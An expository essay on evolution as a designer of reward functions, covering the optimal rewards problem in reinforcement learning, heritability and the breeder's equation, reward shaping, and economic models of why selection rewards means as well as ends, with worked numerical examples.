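# Evolution as a designer of reward functions: the optimal rewards problem and heritable differences in drives

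## Rewards, fitness and heritable differences in drives

Animals learn what to do partly from reward. Food, warmth, company and novelty strengthen the behaviour that led to them, and pain weakens it. Which events have these effects depends largely on inheritance, which natural selection has shaped over many generations. Researchers can therefore study evolution as a slow search for a reward function, the rule that turns a learner's experience into the number it learns to increase. This search is known as the optimal rewards problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from such numbers. The problem is to find the reward function under which a learner, with its particular limits, does best by some separate standard. That standard is fitness, meaning reproductive success, in nature and a score set by the designer in a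 simulation.

Members of a species also differ in what they find rewarding, and some of those differences run in families. A drive is an inherited tendency to find a kind of event rewarding or punishing. For example, one rat may have a stronger drive for novelty than its sister. Both genetics and computer science are relevant to what we can learn from such differences about evolution's search for reward functions. The question also matters to developers who write reward functions for AI systems or have a machine search for them.

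### How a rat learns from reward

A hungry rat is in an alleyway with food at the far end. The rat's *state* at any moment is the information its next choice can depend on, such as its position and how hungry it is. Its *actions* include running, turning back, stopping and eating. After each action the rat receives a *reward*, a single number that is high when it eats and close to zero at most other moments. A *policy* is the rule that links states to actions. For example, part of the policy might be to run forward when hungry and at the entrance. Learning means changing the policy to raise the *return*, the total reward the rat can expect over the future. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight than earlier ones.

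The difficulty is that running at the entrance brings food only later. Many algorithms deal with this delay through a *value function*, a learned estimate of the return to expect from each state. Suppose that eating gives a reward of 1 and that each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The position beside the food then has a value of 1, the position one step back 0.9, the one behind it 0.81, and so on to the entrance. The rat starts without these values. Each time it moves, the algorithm shifts the value of the position it has just left a little towards the reward received plus 0.9 times the value of the new position. Over repeated runs, the estimates spread backwards from the food. Once they reach the entrance, every step forward raises the predicted return. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) explains that this rise itself works as a reward, so the rat no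 longer has to wait for the food to learn that running was a good move.

### Built-in and learned rewards

The food in this example is a *primary* reward, which works without prior learning. Rolls (2025) points out in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that an animal's first sweet taste already acts as a reward, and its first pain as a punishment. A *secondary* reward gets its power by predicting a primary one. Money is a secondary reward, and so is the sight of a food when it regularly comes before the flavour. The two kinds are hard to tell apart from behaviour at a given moment. According to *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, they go with similar choices and similar responses of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system. They differ in their history, as a secondary reward fades unless the animal keeps meeting it together with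 the primary reward it predicts.

Psychologists used this difference to settle an argument about curiosity. In the 1940s and 1950s Clark Hull held that all motivation comes from bodily needs, such as hunger and pain, or from things that an animal has learned to associate with their relief. But under certain conditions hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces when they could have eaten. Rats also crossed electrified grids to reach new places, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Most psychologists rejected the defence of Hull's theory that animals explore because exploring has led to food in the past, and Barto gives two reasons. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such an association, and the opportunity to explore remains rewarding without being paired with food again. Exploration therefore looks like a primary reward.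 It is also the standard example of an *intrinsic* reward, which is a reward for events only distantly related to fitness or to the task.

All of an animal's reward signals arise inside it, those for food as well as those for curiosity, so "intrinsic" rewards can't be distinguished by where their signals originate. Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning usually draw reward as an arrow from the environment to the learner, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call seriously misleading for animals. A food pellet has no reward value in itself. Some part of the nervous system has to register the pellet, take account of the body's condition and produce the signal from which the animal learns. A salty taste, for example, is rewarding to an animal that is short of salt. The "learner" is therefore only one component of the animal, and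 its environment includes the rest of the body as well as the outside world.

Barto describes an experiment with rats in an alleyway that shows how directly the body's condition affects behaviour. Rats that were hungry in both training and testing ran faster than rats that were well fed in both. Rats that trained hungry but were well fed for the test slowed down immediately, before they could have learned from experience that the food was now worth less to them.

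The machinery that computes reward is part of an animal's body, so a heritable change in the body can change what the animal finds rewarding, even if its environment and way of learning stay the same. Natural selection can then act on the resulting differences between animals.

### Two loops, and why evolution rewards more than offspring

Two searches therefore run at once, one nested inside the other. In the inner loop, an animal's values and policy change as it learns during its lifetime, while its reward function stays fixed. In the outer loop, reward functions change across generations, because animals with some reward functions leave more offspring than animals with others. Singh and colleagues expect the outer loop to pick up regularities that hold across all the environments in which a species lives, and learning to deal with what is peculiar to one of them. Evolution can make sweetness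 rewarding because sugar has supplied energy for many generations, but it cannot do the same for the left-hand branch of one particular alley, whose value each rat has to learn for itself.

Rolls also argues that it is more efficient for genes to specify goals than actions. Genes do specify some actions directly, such as a chick's pecking at small grains, but a separate instruction for every situation would take a great deal of genetic information and leave little flexibility. An animal whose genes specify goals can learn any action that reaches them. Rolls suggests about 100 such built-in rewards and punishers, a figure from his theory rather than a count of known mechanisms. Evolution has to calibrate each reward against the others, because an animal that always valued food over water would die of thirst.

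Engineers now build the same arrangement in software. In *Habitats* (2026), a system for evolving the objectives of simulated agents, each individual consists of a small program that computes reward and a policy trained on that reward. Only the reward programs change between generations, and each new one trains a policy from scratch. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evolves only the weight that each component of the reward carries at different stages of training.

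The central puzzle is why animals find anything other than producing offspring rewarding, if selection favours whatever leaves the most offspring. The obvious reward function would reward only offspring. Singh and colleagues call this the fitness-based reward, and their example gives 1 for the birth of a child and 0 for everything else. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Barto quotes, assumed that descendants are what counts in evolution and asked "why do people have utility for anything else?"

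A rat rewarded only for producing offspring would have no reward from which to learn how to eat, hide or find a mate, and would probably die before it had any offspring. Rewarding a step along the way can therefore produce more offspring than rewarding offspring alone. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gives a small example from a simulation, in which a creature was scored only on eating but could not eat while thirsty. It scored best under reward functions that also penalised thirst. The optimal reward function is the one, among those available, that gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness, and it may look quite unlike fitness itself.

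### Heritability and the breeder's equation

The argument so far has assumed that all members of a species share one reward function. To study how members differ, geneticists use heritability, the share of the differences in a trait, within one population and environment, that is associated with genetic differences. According to *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* (2024), the term dates from the 1930s, when it was used to measure how readily farm traits such as milk yield would respond to selective breeding.

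The "differences" here are measured as variance, the average squared distance of individuals from the population mean. For example, the distances that mice in a colony run on an exercise wheel might have a variance of 100 units, with 25 from gene variants that each add or subtract their own effect, 10 from particular combinations of variants, and 65 from everything else, including upbringing and luck. *Broad-sense* heritability counts all the genetic variance and is 0.35 in this case, while *narrow-sense* heritability counts only the additive part and is 0.25. Breeders use the narrow figure because sexual reproduction breaks up most combinations of variants before they reach the offspring.

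The narrow figure enters the breeder's equation:

response to selection = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the average of the animals that become parents and the average of the whole population. The response is the change in the average from one generation to the next. Suppose the mice run 5,000 wheel turns a day on average, and a breeder picks parents that average 7,000. The differential is 2,000 turns, and with a heritability of 0.25 the response is 0.25 × 2,000 = 500, so the offspring should average 5,500. They lose three quarters of their parents' advantage because that part came from causes that parents do not reliably pass on. These numbers are invented, but the long-running experiment behind *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice* (2026) uses this procedure, with the highest-running male and female of each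 litter as parents.

A breeder can also use the same equation to calculate the realised heritability, by dividing the measured response by the differential. *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching*, a study of the plant *Arabidopsis*, calculated it over ten generations and compared each selected line with an unselected one, so that a change in growing conditions would not be mistaken for a response to selection.

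Predicting how a trait will evolve requires measuring selection as well as heritability. In the wild, where nobody picks the parents, researchers have to estimate the selection differential from which animals leave offspring. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* did this for the date on which red deer give birth. Females that gave birth earlier had more offspring over their lives, which yielded a differential of −1.37 days, and the heritability of the date was 0.17. Multiplying the two gives −0.23 days per generation; the study's own estimate was −0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.55 to −0.11. The prediction depended heavily on how the females died. The equation predicted a shift of about two days over the 45 years of the study for those that died naturally, and practically none for those that died in culls.

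### What heritability leaves open

The heritability of a trait does not show how the trait develops. The number of fingers on a human hand depends heavily on genes, but its heritability can be low because much of the variation comes from accidents with machinery, as *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence* notes. *Heritability: Five Battles* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of divorce, which is heritable although genes affect it indirectly, through personality and looks, in ways that depend on local custom. Similarly, a mouse may inherit a tendency to run far because it finds running more rewarding or because it has stronger legs. Heritable differences in behaviour are therefore only indirect evidence of heritable differences in reward functions.

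A high heritability does not mean that a trait is fixed. Some inherited disorders of metabolism, for example, do little harm on the right diet. Heritability can also change with age or circumstances. *Exploratory behavior undergoes genotype–age interactions in a wild bird* estimated the heritability of exploration at 0.31 in juveniles and 0.15 in adults, although the adult estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

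For drives, the most important limit of heritability is that it cannot show how far past selection shaped the mean. If every mouse in the colony ran exactly 1,000 more turns, the mean would rise, but the differences between mice would stay the same, and so would the heritability. Strong selection may even leave little heritable variation, if it removes every variant but one, and a trait that does not affect fitness can be highly heritable.

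### Shared drives and individual differences

Why members of a species share a drive is a separate question from why some have more of it than others, and evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other. Rats in general find new places rewarding, and this should be explained by what exploration did for their ancestors. The difference between a bold rat and its timid sister may have the same explanation, a different one, or no adaptive explanation at all.

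The two questions are easy to confuse in research on human reward. Rolls describes a brain-imaging comparison of people who crave chocolate with people who do not. The sight and flavour of chocolate produced much stronger responses in the cravers in brain regions that represent reward value, but the two groups did not differ in the region that represents taste. This is good evidence that people can differ in how rewarding they find something without differing in how they perceive it, but it does not show whether the difference was inherited. Rolls then proposes that evolution works on natural variation in each reward system, so that every person ends up with a different set of sensitivities. Selection needs heritable variation to work on, as the breeder's equation shows, but the existence of variation does not establish that selection favoured it. Different strengths of a drive may each be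 advantageous in different circumstances, or mutation may supply new variants as fast as selection removes them.

If breeding from the keenest runners raises average wheel running in a mouse colony, the colony must have contained heritable differences in running. The breeding result does not explain why ordinary mice run in wheels in the first place. A simulation in which learners do best when exploration earns a small reward has the opposite limitation. It may explain why a species is curious, but not why some of its members are more curious than others.

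## Reinforcement learning theory: the optimal rewards problem

In textbook reinforcement learning, the learner learns from the same reward function that the designer uses to judge the result. Singh and colleagues used two separate functions, reward for learning and fitness for judging the result. Their formal definition of the optimal reward covers animals as well as programs.

### The definition

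The optimal reward function r\* is:

r\* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)], where M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩

A is the learner, which the field usually calls an *agent*, including its learning algorithm and all its settings, such as how quickly it learns and how often it tries something at random. R is the set of reward functions the learner could have. M is an environment drawn from P, the distribution that specifies how common each environment is. A(r) is the learner equipped with reward function r, and the angle brackets stand for its whole life in M, which produces a history h, the full record of what the learner observed and did. F turns the history into a fitness score, such as the number of offspring. E is the average over environments and chance events within each, and "arg max" picks the r in R with the highest average fitness.

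A computer can apply this definition literally. For each candidate reward function, it simulates many full lives, each in a newly drawn environment, and averages their fitness.

Suppose that 80% of rats are born where food is plentiful and 20% where it is scarce. Rats with a strong drive to explore have 10 offspring where food is plentiful and 1 where it is scarce, while rats with a weak drive have 7 and 6. The strong drive has an expected fitness of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, against 6.8 for the weak one. The strong drive is therefore optimal, although it does much worse where food is scarce. If half the rats were born in each kind of place, expected fitness would be 5.5 for the strong drive and 6.5 for the weak one, so the weak drive would be optimal.

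Singh and colleagues require R to contain the fitness-based reward function, which rewards only the events that count as fitness. The optimal reward function is the best in R, so it does at least as well as the fitness-based one. It may do no better, however, and the guarantee applies only to the true optimum. A search that estimates fitness from a few simulated lives may choose a reward function that scored well by luck. In nature, R may not contain the fitness-based reward function, since a rat has no obvious way to sense how many of its offspring survive to breed.

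The histories depend on the learner as well as the environment, so the best reward function can change with the learner or with the range of environments it faces. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, simulated a creature that could eat an easy food or learn to catch a better one. For some lifespans, making the creature act at random more often was enough to make the best reward function favour the easy food.

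### Six types of agent

A designer can improve a limited learner by changing its reward function, or by giving it more memory, deeper planning or a better learning rule. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compared these options by defining six types of agent. They scored all six on the designer's own objective, which plays the part of fitness. An "internal reward" is whatever reward function the agent learns from.

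| | Settings fixed in advance | Best settings within the designer's limits | Best settings with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from the designer's objective | A | B | C |
| Learns from the best available internal reward | D | E | F |

The settings are everything about the agent except its reward, such as its learning rate or how many steps ahead it plans. "No limits" means that the designer of C or F may choose any rule that links past experience to actions.

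Moving right or down in the table never lowers performance, because each move adds options for the designer without removing any. In symbols, A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E. The ordering does not rank B against D, so it leaves open whether a designer gains more from improving the learner or from improving its reward.

Sorg and colleagues mainly claim that E is strictly better than B in many environments, meaning that a separate internal reward can still improve the learner after the designer has made it as good as the limits allow. They also conjectured that this benefit disappears for unlimited agents. The 2010 paper states the conjecture as an equality between E and F, but that appears to be a slip. The reason it gives is that an unlimited agent can already maximise the designer's objective, which implies that C equals F. If E equalled F, a good reward would fully make up for every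 limit, and the paper's own experiments show that it does not.

Sorg's thesis presents the equality of C and F as a fact. Any agent, whatever its reward, is a rule that links experience to actions. C is already the best such rule for the designer's objective, so changing the reward cannot improve on it. Internal rewards should therefore have less room to help as the available agents approach C.

### A worked example: food in a corridor

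A corridor has seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. An agent starts at the closed end, cell 0, and the food is in cell 6. At each step the agent moves one cell forward or back, except in cell 0, where it can only move forward. To choose a move, it compares the total reward of every two-step plan and takes the first step of the best one, picking at random if several plans tie. As in the earlier alley, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9.

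With a reward for food only, every plan is worth zero until the agent reaches cell 4, so it wanders at random until then. Let T(k) be the expected number of steps from cell k to cell 4. Then T(4) = 0, T(0) = 1 + T(1), and for the cells in between T(k) = 1 + ½T(k − 1) + ½T(k + 1). The solution is T(k) = 16 − k², so the agent wanders for an average of 16 steps before the food comes into view and then needs 2 more, for an average total of 18.

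The designer now adds a bonus of 0.1 for entering a cell that the agent has not visited before. The plan "forward, forward" always leads to two new cells, and a plan that starts with a step back leads to none. The agent therefore walks straight to the food in 6 steps, although it plans no better than before and visiting new cells has no value to the designer.

An agent that looks 6 steps ahead can see the food from the start. It needs 6 steps with a reward for food only, so the bonus adds nothing. The same calculation for other depths gives the following results:

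| Steps of foresight | Expected steps, reward for food only | Expected steps, with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 1 | 26 | 6 |
| 2 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |

An agent with no foresight cannot compare rewards, so it moves at random with or without the bonus. The bonus helps only between the extremes of foresight. Sorg and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated foraging task, and they expect the pattern to hold for other kinds of limits too.

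The bonus looks better in the corridor than it would in a maze because the corridor has no wrong turns. In a maze, the short-sighted agent would also explore the dead ends. A large bonus could harm the far-sighted agent by drawing it into side passages when it could have gone directly to the food. The bonus is a good reward for one learner and useless or harmful for another, though both have the same environment and fitness function.

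### Potential-based shaping

Engineers had been adding rewards to speed up learning long before anyone defined the optimal rewards problem. This practice, called *shaping*, can go wrong. Sorg describes an agent riding a simulated bicycle that received a small reward for travelling towards its goal but no penalty for travelling away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids such failures. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which expresses how desirable the state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the added reward is

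γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount, 0.9 in the corridor. Let the potential of each corridor cell be its number. A step from cell 3 to cell 4 then earns 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6, and the step back earns 0.9 × 3 − 4 = −1.3. The round trip is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × (−1.3) = −0.57, exactly what the agent would get by standing still in cell 3 for two steps. Going in circles earns nothing extra.

The same cancellation happens on any path. When the discounted shaping rewards are added up over n steps, every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is γⁿΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state). As n grows, the first term shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded, leaving −Φ(starting state). This is the same for every policy, so the best policy before shaping is still the best afterwards. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves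 that an added reward of any other form may make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so potential-based shaping is the only safe choice for a designer who knows nothing about the environment.

However, the guarantee concerns the optimal policy, which a bounded learner may never reach. Sorg's creature with the two foods, for example, sometimes had too short a life to learn to catch the better food and profit from it. In that case, the best reward function punished it for eating the better food, so it settled for the easy one, which was the wrong choice for a learner with unlimited time. A shaping reward cannot change which behaviour is best in the long run, so shaping rules out reward functions like this one.

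Shaping can still help a bounded learner while it is learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with a shaping reward makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping reward but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. For many ways of choosing actions, the two also behave identically. An observer could not then tell from behaviour whether evolution had given an animal an inborn reward of this form or the corresponding inborn expectations.

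A good head start requires knowledge of the environment. Cell numbers work as potentials in the corridor because the food is at the far end. If the food might be in either of two corridors, no single set of cell potentials would guide the agent correctly in both cases, but a bonus for entering new cells would still make it search. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extended the theory to such cases by letting the potential depend on the agent's whole history. For example, the potential could be the number of different cells visited so far. Entering a fourth cell would then earn 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6, and returning to an old one would earn 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3.

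Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of a learner's situation into the value of the information it has gathered and the value of its position. Novelty bonuses reward gains in information, and bonuses for approaching a goal reward gains in position. Either kind misleads the learner when it does not match the true value. A learner rewarded for accurate predictions may stare at a blank wall, and one rewarded for events it cannot predict may keep watching a television that changes channel at random, although nothing on it is useful.

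They proved that history-based potentials leave the best learning algorithm unchanged, where "best" counts the reward earned during learning as well as afterwards. If the potential also never falls and has an upper limit, as with a count of cells visited in a finite maze, the best final policy is unchanged too. A bounded learner, however, may be unable to run the best learning algorithm or reach the best policy. The classical guarantee also assumes a fixed potential, whereas in modern systems the guidance often changes as the learner improves. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the relationship between the speed of such changes and the stability of learning as unresolved.

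### Rewards compared with scores for final positions

A chess program that looks a few moves ahead has to judge the positions where it stops. It usually does this with a *leaf-evaluation heuristic*, which gives each of those positions a score that stands in for everything that might happen afterwards. Sorg asked whether a designed reward function gives an agent with limited foresight any benefit that such a score could not.

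Potential-based shaping gives a planning agent no advantage over a score for the final state of each plan, because both rank plans in exactly the same way. The shaping rewards along a plan of n steps add up to γⁿΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state). All the plans that an agent compares at one moment have the same starting state, so the second term doesn't affect their ranking.

Other reward functions can do more because they can depend on the route. Suppose two paths of equal length lead from a burrow to the same clearing. Neither has food, but one has thorns. A score for the clearing must treat the two paths alike, whereas a reward function can punish contact with the thorns.

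Whether this extra freedom is useful depends on the planner. If an agent correctly works out every possibility up to its planning limit, its only error is to ignore what comes later. A perfect score for the final states corrects that error completely, so no reward function can do better. But in large problems, planners sample only some possible futures, which introduces errors at every stage of a plan. Unlike a score for the final states, rewards can counteract these errors where they arise.

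Sorg tested this in the board game Othello with a program that sampled 100 continuations before each move. The reward functions and the final-position scores used the same information about the board. When the program looked 2 moves ahead, the reward functions had no advantage. At 16 moves they beat all the final-position scores, and at 32 moves the best of each kind did about equally well. Sorg suspects that 100 samples were too few for either method to work well at that length. The result supports the theory, but it also shows that route-dependent rewards can be better only at intermediate search depths.

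### Different rewards, same behaviour

Shaping is one of several ways to change a reward function without changing the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) defines two others. *Positive linear scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if a lever delivers food half the time, a reward of 1 for each delivery has the same average as a reward of ½ for each press. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the *constant shift*, in which every reward rises or falls by the same amount. This leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends, but it may matter a great deal in a task that can end, because a learner that loses a little reward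 at every step has a reason to finish early.

For learners that reliably find and follow the optimal policy, such reward functions are interchangeable. For many others they are not:

- **Learners that choose with some randomness.** A common model makes better actions more likely without making them certain, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power of each action's value. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the learner picks the better one 73% of the time. Doubling all the rewards raises this to 88%. Making the choices half as random would have exactly the same effect, so behaviour alone cannot separate a stronger drive from steadier choices.
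- **Learners that start with the wrong expectations.** With a discount of 0.99, subtracting 0.01 from every reward lowers every long-run return by 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1. If the learner's estimates all start near zero, whatever it tries turns out to be disappointing and the untried actions look better, so it explores. The best fitness-based rewards in the simulations of Singh and colleagues worked in this way, with a small penalty for being hungry. Similarly, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that adding a constant to all potentials can make learning more efficient, including in systems based on neural networks.
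- **Learners with short foresight.** In the corridor, potentials equal to the cell numbers would lead the agent with 2 steps of foresight straight to the food. They would make no difference to the agent that looks 6 steps ahead.

These equivalences limit what inherited behaviour can reveal about inherited rewards. If two rats differ only in the scale of their rewards, and each always takes the action it values most, they will behave identically. Selection then cannot favour one scale over the other, because fitness depends on the rats' histories, which are the same.

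### What the theory leaves open

The definition specifies what an optimal reward function is, but not how to find one. Singh and colleagues deliberately did not commit to a particular evolutionary process, and searched for good reward functions by testing tens of thousands of candidates. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) notes that such exhaustive search does not scale. Later methods instead improve a reward function gradually by following the slope of performance. Evolution cannot test every candidate either. It modifies what already exists, and may stop at a reward function that is better than similar ones but far from the best. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) finds a similar gap in theories that derive reward from the body's need to keep its internal conditions within safe limits. These theories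 attribute the limits to evolution, but a full account of goals would also need to formalize the evolutionary process.

The definition also ignores the resources used to search for a reward function. *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes *weak mitigation*, in which a better reward function exists, from *strong mitigation*, in which it is still better after accounting for the resources used to find it. Strong mitigation is the harder test for an agent that has to find its own reward function, since it could have used the same computing time for planning. For an animal, most of the search took place in earlier generations.

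The answer also depends on which candidates the set R contains. Sorg points out that a reward function can amount to a complete list of instructions, with 0 for the prescribed action in each state and −1 for any other. In the corridor, a penalty for stepping back would bring the short-sighted agent to the food in 6 steps, just as the bonus for new cells does. If a search finds that curiosity is optimal, this may be partly because the researcher included curiosity among the candidates and left such instructions out. Testing reward functions in varied environments makes the difference between curiosity and such instructions clearer, because a penalty for stepping back fails when the food is behind the agent.

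Finally, the definition assumes a fixed distribution of environments, but an animal's environment includes other animals that are also learning and evolving. Liu and colleagues extended the definition to teams that share one objective by looking for the best combination of individual rewards. They found that giving team members different rewards can help them specialise. Competition is harder to analyse, and Sorg left it to future work. A strong drive to explore may benefit an animal when few others have it, but not when every new feeding place is already crowded. The best reward function for one animal then depends on the reward functions of the others, and there may be no single optimum for the whole population. If the distribution of environments is fixed, the definition yields one best reward function, or several that are exactly tied, so it doesn't explain why selection would maintain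 different drives in the same population.

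## Economic theory: why evolution would reward means as well as ends

Economists have their own explanation for why anything other than offspring is rewarding. It starts from what an individual does not know, whereas the optimal rewards problem starts from how well an individual can learn. Economists call the quantity that an individual tries to increase *utility*, which corresponds to reward in reinforcement learning.

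### Evolution as principal, individual as agent

The economists' models borrow from contract theory. A *principal*, such as the owner of a firm, relies on an *agent*, such as a manager, who knows more about the daily work. The owner cannot check every decision, so the contract pays the manager for results. The evolutionary version is a metaphor in which natural selection is the owner, the individual is the manager, and the reward function is the contract, though nobody writes it.

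Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, use foraging to illustrate this division of control. Selection can shape an animal's tastes to reflect the lasting benefits of a balanced diet, while the animal finds the best feeding places for itself.

An owner who knew something useful could tell the manager. Evolution can't tell an animal that fatty food is a good source of energy. That fact has influenced evolution only by being true for a long time and affecting which animals survived. But evolution can change what the animal wants, which no employer can do.

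### The accept-or-reject model

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, reduced the problem to a single decision. An individual can accept or reject an option, such as eating some food. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. Its probability is p after accepting and q after rejecting, and both vary from one occasion to the next. Accepting is the right choice when Δ = p − q is positive. The individual cannot observe Δ, but it forms an estimate, δ, from signals such as a rival near the food or a recent drought.

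Let success give a reward of 1 and failure 0, and let y be an extra reward for the act of eating. The individual then accepts if y + δ is positive. Selection can change y, but the model holds the method of estimation fixed.

Suppose the individual always underrates eating by 0.1, so that δ = Δ − 0.1. If eating would raise its chance of success from 0.70 to 0.75, Δ is 0.05 and δ is −0.05, so without an extra reward it refuses the food. With an extra reward of y = 0.1, δ + y is 0.05, so it eats. If a nearby predator lowers Δ to −0.05, δ + y is −0.15 + 0.1 = −0.05, and it still refuses. An extra reward of 0.1 corrects every decision because it exactly cancels the error. A reward of 0.3 would be too large, because the individual would eat even when eating lowered its chance of success by 0.15.

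When errors are less regular, the best y satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The left side is the average true difference when the estimate equals −y, the point at which the individual is indifferent. The best reward therefore makes the individual indifferent exactly when eating and refusing are equally good on average. An individual that interprets its signals correctly needs no extra reward and would do best if only success were rewarding.

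Evolution might instead have improved the estimates. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that it cannot perfect them, because the individual has to apply one rule to signals that differ in reliability. They defend this assumption by arguing that tastes evolve much more easily than knowledge. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whichever taste works best, however complicated the reasons. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would require far more changes to the brain. People also have too few children to learn from experience which nutrients produce healthy babies.

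### Unseen value and close decisions

In this model, the reward for an action should match only the part of its value to survival and reproduction that the individual fails to see. If eating raises the chance of success by 0.4 and the individual estimates 0.3, the best extra reward is 0.1. Likewise, someone who enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate reward for courtship.

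Even the average error can be a poor guide to the best reward, because a small change in reward affects a decision only when the individual is nearly indifferent. Suppose that the true difference averages 0.1 + 0.5δ when the individual estimates it as δ. At a typical estimate of 0.6, the true difference averages 0.4, so the individual usually overrates eating. But at an estimate of −0.1 it averages 0.05, and the individual refuses food that it should eat. The best reward is y = 0.2, which makes the individual eat whenever its estimate is above −0.2, the point at which the true difference averages 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0. The reward must favour eating, even though the individual usually overrates it, because the individual's mistakes occur in close decisions.

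The push should be stronger when the estimates are less informative. With 0.1 + 0.2δ, the best y rises to 0.5. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why nobody can choose to stop blinking for long. People are unlikely ever to have reliable evidence that they should stop blinking, so the urge to blink overrides almost any belief.

### Errors that differ between settings

An individual may judge some situations more accurately than others. Hunters can often tell whether a trip is dangerous, but after years of plenty they may wrongly conclude that they can safely leave a meal uneaten. Suppose they underrate eating by 0.1 when the meat has to be hunted and by 0.3 when it is in front of them. No single reward for eating meat corrects both errors. With a reward of 0.1 they leave too many meals uneaten, and with a reward of 0.3 they go on hunts that are too dangerous.

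Samuelson and Swinkels solve this by letting the reward depend on what else is available. Eating meat could give 0.1, and leaving visible meat could give −0.2. When the meat is there, eating it then gives 0.3 more than refusing it. When the hunters are deciding whether to set out, there is no meat to leave, so the incentive is only 0.1.

With such a reward function, resisting visible food is worse than never having seen it, so a person might put away a bowl of cashews before dinner even if certain not to eat any. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that temptation may be a useful adaptation and need not result from a mismatch between inherited tastes and modern life. They show that selection could favour temptation, but not that it evolved in humans for this reason. Their predictions also depend on fine details of the individual's information. In one of their examples, the best reward function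 distorts choices where information is better, but not where it is poor.

### How far inherited tastes should override judgement

In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) explicitly combine inherited information with an animal's own observations. Suppose that an animal must decide how much fat to store, and that its fitness falls with the square of the distance from the right amount. The experience of past generations suggests 10 units, and the animal's own observations suggest 20. If the inherited information is three times as precise, the best compromise is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 12.5 units.

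The animal can reach this amount without knowing that its ancestors did best with 10. Its utility only has to include, besides fitness, a penalty of 3 times the squared distance from 10. It then chooses the amount x that minimises (x − 20)² + 3(x − 10)², which is 12.5. The weight on the inherited term is λ/(1 − λ), where λ is the inherited share of the total precision. Here λ is 0.75, so the weight is 3. The weight approaches zero as the animal's own information becomes far more precise than the inherited information, and grows without limit as the animal's own information becomes useless.

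Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers are the greater danger because hikers cross so many of them, yet hikers worry more about polar bears. People rarely have a good reason to approach a large carnivore, so an inborn fear can be strong. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and the hiker on the bank is in the best position to judge them. This anecdote doesn't test the theory, but it shows why the strength of a drive may not match the size of the danger.

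In Rayo and Robson's model, the individual makes the best choice that the combined information allows. This result is more optimistic than that of Samuelson and Swinkels, whose individuals still make avoidable mistakes. However, both models give the individual some reward for reproductive success itself and assume that it can estimate how its actions affect that success, which is doubtful for a rat.

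### Limited happiness and a moving reference point

Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, take for granted that people enjoy things such as food, and ask how enjoyment should rise with the amount. They assume that the brain can produce only a limited range of happiness and cannot detect small differences in it.

Suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 1 and that a forager cannot rank two actions whose expected happiness differs by 0.05 or less. If harvests range from 0 to 100 fruits and happiness rises evenly over that range, each fruit adds 0.01, so the forager cannot distinguish actions whose average harvests differ by 5 fruits or less. Now suppose that all harvests fall between 40 and 60 fruits. The old scale would use only the happiness levels from 0.4 to 0.6. A new scale that rises evenly from 0 at 40 fruits to 1 at 60 makes each fruit worth 0.05, so the forager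 can detect any difference in average harvest greater than 1 fruit. The drawback is that all harvests below 40 would feel equally bad and all those above 60 equally good.

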